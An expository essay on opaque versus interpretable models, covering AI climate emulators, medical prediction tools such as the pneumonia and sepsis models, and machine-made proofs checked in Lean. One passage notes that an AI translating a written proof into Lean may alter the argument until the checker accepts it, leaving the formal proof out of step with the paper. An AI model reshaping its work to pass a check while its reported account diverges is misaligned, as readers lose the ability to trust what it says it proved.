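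Some AI climate models, called *emulators*, learn the whole behavior of the atmosphere from data. Others are hybrid models. NeuralGCM, for example, solves the equations of motion for large-scale air flow and uses a neural network for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as clouds. CliMA, another hybrid, also calculates radiation from physics and conserves mass and energy. It uses a learned model for snow, partly because the snow conditions of a warmer world probably already occur somewhere in today's range of latitudes and altitudes.

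The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) compares such models under common rules. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), six groups submitted eight models trained on ERA5, nearly all using only data from 1979 to 2014. The models received the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice and had to simulate the atmosphere through 2024. The rules excluded CO₂ as an input because a network could infer the date from the gas's steady rise and memorize when particular events happened.

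Most of the AI models matched ERA5's average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, did. That is a modest achievement, since they had trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 had not. The groups then made the ocean 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. Physics-based models predict that land would warm even more than the ocean. The AI models disagreed with one another:

| Model | Type | Response over land |
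|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Hybrid | Warms more than the ocean |
| DLESyM | Emulator | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Emulators | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Emulators | Cools |

NeuralGCM-HRD's result suggests that built-in physics helps, but it is only one model (the eighth entry was a coarser version of it). DLESyM shows that an emulator can also produce a plausible result, though the way its land input was set may have contributed. DLESyM fills in sea temperatures across the continents, so the experiment also raised its input over land by 2 °C or 4 °C. Four of the other emulators used a fixed value over land, which the experiment left unchanged. Henn and colleagues say these choices don't fully explain the differences in the results.

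### Correct trends for the wrong reasons

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) compared the same AIMIP models with many physics-based ones for 1981 to 2014, which falls within the training data. Land warmed by 0.96 °C in ERA5. The middle 90% of the physics-based simulations warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 °C, while the middle 90% of the AIMIP simulations ranged from 0.28 °C of cooling to 1.18 °C of warming. Of the AIMIP models, NeuralGCM was the most consistent with the physics-based ones. The two groups had a similar spread in wind trends.

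Some models matched the record without representing its causes. High above the equator, the wind regularly reverses direction in a cycle called the quasi-biennial oscillation. cBottle-1.3's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones during the training years, but about −0.1 from 2015. The model uses the date and sea temperatures to generate each moment separately, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had memorized which winds went with which sea temperatures. Most of the emulators also correctly showed the stratosphere cooling, although their inputs included neither CO₂ nor ozone, the main causes.

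Baxter and colleagues also ran ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that takes CO₂ as an input, with observed sea temperatures but constant CO₂. Its warming over land disappeared. When physics-based models run with observed sea temperatures but with CO₂ and other outside influences fixed at preindustrial levels, they keep about two-thirds of the warming, 0.60 °C out of 0.90 °C. ACE2-ERA5's land warming therefore depended on its CO₂ input, whereas in the physics-based models most of the warming reaches the land through the ocean. Researchers can run this test without understanding the network's internals, because changing one input is as easy in an opaque model as in an understood one.

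Better training data can correct this kind of mistake. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) worked with emulators of SHiELD, a physics-based model. An earlier version, trained on simulations at one, two and four times recent CO₂ levels, correctly reproduced a climate at three times the recent level. But when CO₂ suddenly quadrupled, it violated the conservation of energy: its atmosphere jumped to the final, warmer state within about 90 days, while the ocean below had barely begun to warm.

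This happened because ocean temperature and CO₂ had always risen together in the training data. Clark and colleagues therefore ran nine new five-year simulations in SHiELD. The ocean warmed by 1 °C per year, and CO₂ changed every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. A new emulator trained on a mix of old and new simulations handled both the sudden quadrupling of CO₂ and a 4 °C warmer ocean, even though it used about 25% fewer training examples than either earlier version. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that coping with many interventions requires causal knowledge. The emulator remained opaque, but it could learn the separate effects of ocean warming and CO₂ only because a physics-based model supplied experiments that nobody can perform on the Earth.

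### Variability and rare heat

Planners also need to know how far the weather will depart from its average. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five AI models from AIMIP with five physics-based ones. Compared with the ERA5 reanalysis, the AI models varied too little and the physics-based models varied too much, by a larger margin. The AI models' threshold for the hottest 1% of months over land was more than 1 °C lower than that of the physics-based models. The physics-based models also had larger errors in their average climate.

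The AI models agreed more closely with one another than the physics-based models did, but this is weak evidence that they are right, since they were all trained on ERA5. With a 2 °C warmer ocean, the variance between their land temperatures roughly doubled. This understates the disagreement because it excludes cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models that simulated cooling over land.

For rare extremes, combining the two kinds of model can work better than using either alone. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimated how often very severe heat waves occur in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They ran 400 simulations in parallel. At intervals, an AI emulator forecast which ones were heading toward a heat wave, and the program copied those and stopped others, keeping track of the probabilities. This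 gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Without the AI guidance, 400 simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The emulator alone gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves expected once a decade, but it was accurate enough to rank the simulations, and PlaSim simulated the physics of the heat waves.

### What no test can yet show

Lancelin and colleagues could check their answer against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations, but no such check exists for the Earth's future climate. Beucler and colleagues stress that an emulator's success on unseen simulations shows that it reproduces the model that produced them, which may itself be wrong. Tests on simulations of past climates have the same limitation. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports that AI ocean emulators can reproduce changes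 in a simulated climate of several thousand years ago, but that simulation also comes from a physics-based model. The AIMIP experiments with a warmer ocean have no correct answer to compare with, only researchers' expectations from physics-based models.

Nobody can verify physics-based models in an unobserved climate either, and they disagree about how much warming a given rise in CO₂ would cause. They also make errors in the observed climate, where their upper tropical atmosphere warms almost twice as fast as ERA5's. One version of NeuralGCM comes closer. The case for trusting physics-based models in a warmer world depends on their treatment of radiation and energy conservation, which scientists have tested in many settings besides the climate record. That case is weaker for clouds, because developers have tuned cloud parameterizations to today's climate.

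## Case reports and field studies in medicine

Doctors choose treatments based on what they expect to happen, and those treatments change the outcome. Hospital records therefore show how patients fared under the care they received, which can be a poor guide to how they would fare under different care. This is a problem for any system that learns from such records, whether the system is interpretable or opaque.

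### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

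A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a real pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept them alive.

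Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal this fault. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned this too, although they infer it from the rule-based program and report no direct check. The project team could have corrected the asthma pattern, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because it didn't know what other such patterns they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have had low death rates because they were treated aggressively. The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

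The team could also have found this pattern in a network by switching the asthma input on and off and comparing the predictions, much as Baxter and colleagues held CO₂ constant in a climate emulator. Checking 46 inputs one at a time is quick, but there are also 1,035 pairs of inputs, and in a network the effect of one input can depend on all the others. The readable rule let doctors notice the problem without having suspected it.

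In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pairwise interaction terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model again treated asthma as protective, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had missed. The curve for heart rate exposed a quirk in the data. A rate of zero, recorded for 91% of patients, meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

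Inspecting the asthma term revealed a problem but not the correct value. Each term in this model is added to the log odds of death. If a patient's other measurements imply a 10% risk and asthma contributes −0.5, the model predicts 6.3%. Deleting the term raises the prediction to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 15.5%. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or having experts make it positive. The records aren't enough to choose between these options, because they probably contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Withholding that care to collect better data would be unethical.

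In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana describes the unrepaired model, which keeps the original value, as right for health insurers, because they want to predict deaths under existing care. A hospital deciding whom to admit instead needs to know what would happen if that care changed.

### Readable and opaque models on the same patients

Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model on the pneumonia records and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days of leaving it:

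| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Return within 30 days (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones. The table doesn't include neural networks, but the 1990s networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these pneumonia patients, which puts them roughly level with the best additive model.

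In the second task, the models learned from 195,901 patients treated in 2011 and 2012, and the team tested them on 100,823 patients from 2013. The readable model did as well as boosted trees on these later patients. Without a test on patients from the training years, though, it is unclear whether either model lost accuracy, and one year at one hospital is a mild shift. The readable model was also harder to read at this scale because it had 4,456 terms. The team explained it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients.

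### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

An X-ray reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 inputs, far too many to check one by one. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. A model trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

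The network could raise its score by recognizing where an X-ray came from, because the labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

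To find out whether networks exploit such clues, the team built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the rates at Mount Sinai and NIH varied. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they depend on 39 cases of pneumonia. Still, both training sets had the same number of patients and the same overall rate, so the results are strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

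The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 exaggerates how much ability the network lost in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It was therefore no worse at separating patients within Indiana than within the hospitals it knew. The main failure was in the combined test, which greatly overstated the performance of a mediocre network.

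In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote describes a 2021 study that found similar shortcuts in networks for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text markers, image edges or the position of patients' shoulders. Grote adds that larger training sets have made networks more robust in general computer vision, but that privacy rules make medical datasets hard to enlarge.

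### Two versions of a sepsis alert

A well-known failure of a medical prediction model in use involved a much simpler kind of model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

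Epic had reported much better results, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins.

This first version was a logistic regression. Like COMPAS, it was secret but counts as an understood system, since its designers could read every weight. Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses boosted trees, which are opaque, and that each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For the last row of this table, they set each alert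 threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Version 1 (regression) | Version 2 (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The opaque version was better at every site, and its AUC varied less between sites. This is direct evidence that a simple formula is not necessarily more stable. But Epic changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show that opacity helped. All four systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients, and Wong and colleagues can't say how it would perform without this adjustment. They also suspect that using antibiotic orders as an input hurt version 1, because it then partly detected what doctors had already begun to treat.

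The second version still has serious weaknesses. It gives no dependable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the study had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. To catch sepsis that begins within four hours, staff have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each real case.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, so that its scores couldn't influence treatment. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three official definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team counted only patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the higher figure therefore came from recognizing that people well enough to go home didn't have sepsis. The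 AUC also fell to 0.75 when the team used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Cutting off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures didn't cause a similar drop. The team trained the model on patients from 2023 and found no decline in performance during almost six months of 2024, which is reassuring, although the period was short.

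### Drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives. If a trial showed that they did, a hospital might reasonably use them without knowing how boosted trees combine hundreds of measurements. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, more generally, evidence that a treatment works can justify using it even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it works, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors have also relied on plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this theory was false.

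Grote summarizes the argument that medicine should hold a machine learning model to the same standard as any other intervention, preferably a randomized trial, and that its opacity doesn't matter if it passes. On this view, preferring simple models that are less accurate could lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers this charge of "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. An accurate system is of little use to patients if their doctors ignore it.

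Grote's main objection is that the results of software trials carry over to new settings less well than those of drug trials. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect outside the trial, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the patients or the labeling differ. Grote cites a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

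This objection is sound, but it is a stronger argument for testing models at each hospital than for making them readable. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings, and version 1 of the sepsis model illustrates why it isn't sufficient. He favors readable models because people can look for confounders in them before an accident. He distinguishes *strong* interpretability, as in a regression or a decision tree, from *moderate* interpretability, as in a neural network with some readable parts, and doubts that strongly interpretable models can match neural networks on images.

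Grote's example of the moderate kind is a network for mammograms that compares the edge of a lump with typical edges it learned with the help of radiologists' markings. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network or shown that it reduces diagnostic errors. He prefers a model with stable performance to one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others, but he offers little evidence that interpretable models are more stable.

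### Models that change with each update

Developers retrain medical AI systems to keep up with changing patients and equipment. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting problem *update opacity*, which means that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behavior. For example, a system might suggest one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update, a different one for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. Two such patients could also get different diagnoses on the same day at two hospitals that have each retrained their own copy. The newer answer isn't necessarily better, since added data can make a model less accurate overall or for some groups.

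Differences between sites can be large. To catch 60% of cases, the sepsis model needed an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds, a patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a score means.

Hatherley cites experiments from 2019 in which updates disrupted users' sense of when to trust a system. The combined accuracy of users and system dropped sharply and recovered only as the users adjusted. This can happen even when the new version is more accurate by itself. Updates also weaken the comparison with drugs, because a trial of one version provides only indirect evidence about the next. Hatherley questions computational reliabilism, the view that a system's demonstrated reliability justifies accepting its outputs, because a system may be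 more reliable than doctors for the whole population but less reliable for one group of patients.

A readable model makes the effects of retraining easier to check. After retraining the pneumonia model, a hospital could compare the old and new curves and see whether the asthma term had turned negative again. With an opaque model, it could rerun a fixed set of test patients, but this would reveal changed answers only for patients like those in the set. Hatherley's argument is mostly conceptual, however, and doesn't show how often updates harm patients.

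### Genetic evidence for drug targets

Doctors can use a treatment safely without knowing its mechanism, as they have with aspirin and lithium. Causal knowledge might still help earlier, when companies decide which drugs to test, since only about 10% of drug programs that enter human trials end in approval. Most drugs act on a particular protein, the *target*, and genetics can provide evidence that the gene for this protein affects a disease. This is unusually strong evidence of cause, because a disease can't change the genes a person inherited.

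In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against published links between genes and traits, and found genetic support for about 7%. The success rate from the first human trials to approval was 2.6 times as high with genetic support as without it. If 9% of unsupported programs succeeded, for example, about 23% of supported ones would, so most would still fail.

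Several details suggest that causal knowledge explains at least part of the difference. The ratio was 3.7 for evidence from the main catalogue of inherited diseases, where researchers usually know which gene is responsible. For associations found by scanning the genomes of large populations, the ratio rose with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. Genetic support also mattered most in phase two and three trials, which test whether a drug works, and least in phase one.

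The comparison is observational, so other differences between the drug programs could contribute. Rare inherited diseases, for example, face different rules for approval and payment. Researchers found most of the genetic evidence after the drug programs had begun. This timing means companies can't have produced the result just by trying harder with targets they knew had genetic support, but it leaves open how much they would gain by choosing targets for their genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this point about earlier studies of the same kind. But King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from inherited diseases predicted later successes. Outsiders can't easily check the figure of 2.6 because it depends on proprietary data, a problem that *ct-validation*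 (2026) tries to solve with an open program for such comparisons.

Genetic support also provides only a modest understanding, because it identifies a gene that matters without explaining how the gene causes the disease. Minikel and colleagues also couldn't account for whether a drug should block or boost the gene's protein. In type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes with evidence from inherited forms of the disease. The 217 genes that population scans had found before 2020 include those 4 but only one other target of an approved drug, and the 645 found since include 2 such targets. Developers who know the right gene still need a molecule that changes its protein in the right direction and a trial to find out whether patients benefit.

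## Machine-made proofs in mathematics

People can check a mathematical proof on the page, whoever or whatever produced it. If a program that nobody understands reports that 1,000,001 is not prime because it equals 101 × 9,901, anyone can confirm this by multiplying. Companies can test a drug or a sepsis alert only on patients, which takes time, and the result may not hold at another hospital.

Mathematics makes it possible to separate two kinds of opacity. An *opaque producer* finds proofs by a mechanism nobody has worked out, as large language models do. An *opaque product* is a proof that nobody grasps, even if every line is correct. An opaque producer can find a proof that students will one day learn, and a program that people fully understand can generate a proof too long for anyone to take in.

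### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A core program, the *kernel*, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This check doesn't depend on the proof's strategy or who wrote it. Someone who trusts the kernel only has to understand the theorem's statement to rely on the result.

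Even that can be difficult, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, explains. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version makes the same claim for all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. This slip is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because the kernel could accept a proof of something much weaker than the theorem.

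In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers and supplied Lean code for 290 of their theorems. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Lean has also had a *soundness bug*, a fault in the kernel that could let it accept a false proof. These are reasons to check what a given piece of code proves, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Lean certifies proofs well beyond the level that journals normally demand.

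A Lean check doesn't guarantee that the paper people read is correct. An AI system usually translates the written argument into Lean, and it may change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. It also argues that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. The theorem is still proved, since the Lean proof is complete without the written one. But mathematicians would learn from the written proof, which the kernel never checked.

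Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found a milder mismatch in Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof. The proof follows the broad strategy of the human one, but some intermediate results cover only the special curves that Fermat's theorem requires, so they might be too narrow to use on other problems. Asher found no mathematical error.

### Mistakes in a proof that people understood

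A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and together they form a *group*. All finite groups are built from *simple* groups, much as molecules are built from atoms. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Scientific American describes a shorter account, a 350-page overview by four specialists.

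Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom staff, rewrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. Most of the problems this exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. But 34 places needed more substantial changes, and the most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved the theorem a different way.

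So mathematicians had relied for decades on a proof that specialists understood but that contained a faulty step. The Lean version is more reliable, but reading it at one line per second would take a person about 16 months without a break. The specialists' understanding still had some value as evidence, because they were right about the theorem even though they were wrong about some details.

The Lean version also depends on human judgment in one place, the about 5,600 lines of definitions behind its statement of the theorem. The Xena post reported in November that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and impossible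 to prove.

### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's argument

Mathematicians were arguing about proofs that nobody could read through long before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of almost 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed, case by case, that no such map could contain any of them. People had written the program and knew how it worked, but the resulting proof was opaque because no person could go through all the cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked version, which settled any doubts about correctness but did not make the proof easier to understand.

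In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial mainly because people wanted to understand why four colours are enough, not because they doubted the proof. He compared this to printing a table of the first 10,000 primes and then realizing that one didn't want a list of answers. For Thurston, the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and proofs are one way to do that.

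His evidence came partly from his own career. Early on, he quickly proved major theorems about *foliations*, ways of dividing a space into layers, in papers that outsiders found hard to follow. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, although many interesting questions remained. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and many of them went on to prove their own theorems. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his 2010 remark that mathematics exists only in a living community that "spreads understanding". This is one man's account of two different fields, but it gives a reason to worry about large numbers of correct proofs that nobody can follow.

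Thurston also had a personal stake in the argument. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out, he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published research. One disputed example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas before anyone could check the details. They had judged the ideas correctly, but the proof contained a gap, which Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair.

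### What people added to an AI's algorithm

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, which takes about n³ steps by the textbook method. After decades of failed attempts to lower these exponents, computer scientists hypothesized that this was impossible and used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

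Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, with running-time exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would save only about 1% of the steps, before counting overheads that they call enormous. The algorithm is therefore currently useless as software, and its value lies in what people can learn from it.

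An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm in a single session without human input, after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Fast methods for multiplying two tables of numbers break the calculation into a branching tree of smaller multiplications. If someone needs only some entries of the result, the program can skip branches that contribute only to the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this strategy with other formulas and failed. The model's algorithm uses a formula Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, in which the needed entries share enough branches for the skipping to save time.

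The two researchers made several changes:

- *Simpler presentation*: they rewrote the algorithm so that non-specialists could follow it. They left out versions with slightly better exponents because those were much more complicated.
- *Known connections*: they replaced the model's route from the core algorithm to the two problems with published *reductions*, which turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. Researchers had built these mainly to argue that problems were hard. Now the same reductions speed up dozens of other problems, including comparing tree-shaped data.
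- *New results*: they extended the algorithm to answer questions that arrive one at a time, and used this to refute parts of three other conjectures.

The last two changes depended on knowing how the algorithm works and what others had already proved. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's public model, throughout the project, so these changes don't show what people can do unaided. When the paper was finished, Anthropic used an internal model to certify its main results in Lean, so the researchers' understanding wasn't the only safeguard against error.

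### Whether others reuse the ideas

A *minimum spanning tree* is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The best earlier method without random choices was nearly as fast, so the improvement hardly matters in practice, but whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

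That same month, Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026) cited the result in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, for a building block in their algorithm for finding the set of links with the least total weight whose removal splits a network in two. This is weak evidence that the AI's ideas are spreading, because people can use a spanning-tree routine without knowing how it works. They also cited a randomized method from 1995, which might have been enough, since their own algorithm is also randomized. The extension by Alman and Vassilevska Williams is better evidence, because they had to modify the AI's idea to get new theorems.

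Specialists can also come to understand a difficult machine-made proof after its release. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that within weeks the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had studied the proof with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and was explaining it in whiteboard talks. They also used the AI model GPT-6 Astra, so one opaque system helped people understand another's proof. Few proofs are likely to get this much attention from leading experts.

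### A conference that asks for explanations

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI. For the 2026 meeting, its *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from an AI tool, partly to help them find technical mistakes before submitting. The experimental rules for 2027 also address understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

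The rules therefore allow an opaque AI system to produce a proof, but they require a person who can explain it. A video is an imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote.

### Why other fields can't copy this

Jaffe and Quinn, replying to Thurston, remarked that other sciences have far less effective tools than mathematics for establishing reliability. Forecasters can score a weather model only after the weather has happened, and a model that scores well on ordinary days may still be unreliable in a record heatwave. Biologists can confirm one predicted protein structure by experiment and still be misled by the next. A proof covers every case in the theorem's statement, including cases unlike any seen before, so distribution shift does not affect a checked theorem. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a checked proof even when an opaque system produced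 it, but a hospital has no comparable way to check a diagnosis.

Even in mathematics, a proof guarantees only the theorem as stated, not that its equations describe the physical world. OpenAI's fluid-flow theorem concerns equations whose solutions can reach infinite speeds. Real water can't flow infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it before that point, and only physics and experiments can show where.

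## What counts as scientific understanding, and whether opaque models can supply it

Thurston wanted proofs to explain why a theorem is true, and many scientists want something similar from their models. People can use a network to predict a heatwave without knowing what causes it. Philosophers disagree about what a person needs beyond a prediction to understand the heatwave, so they also disagree about whether an opaque model can help.

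In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt gives an influential account on which scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, fits the observations and doesn't contradict itself. A theory is *intelligible* to people who have the skills to use it. One sign of this is that they can foresee its typical consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A neural network that predicted the pressure to six decimal places would not give anyone this ability.

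The main difficulty is that a theory can be easy to use but false. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies had an intelligible theory of how breast cancer returns. De Regt also requires a theory to fit the observations, but this could rule out the surgeons' theory only after trials had produced the relevant observations. His account also makes intelligibility depend on people's skills, so opaque models may still contribute to understanding. A network need not be intelligible if people can use it to arrive at an intelligible theory.

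### Which parts of a computation can be opaque

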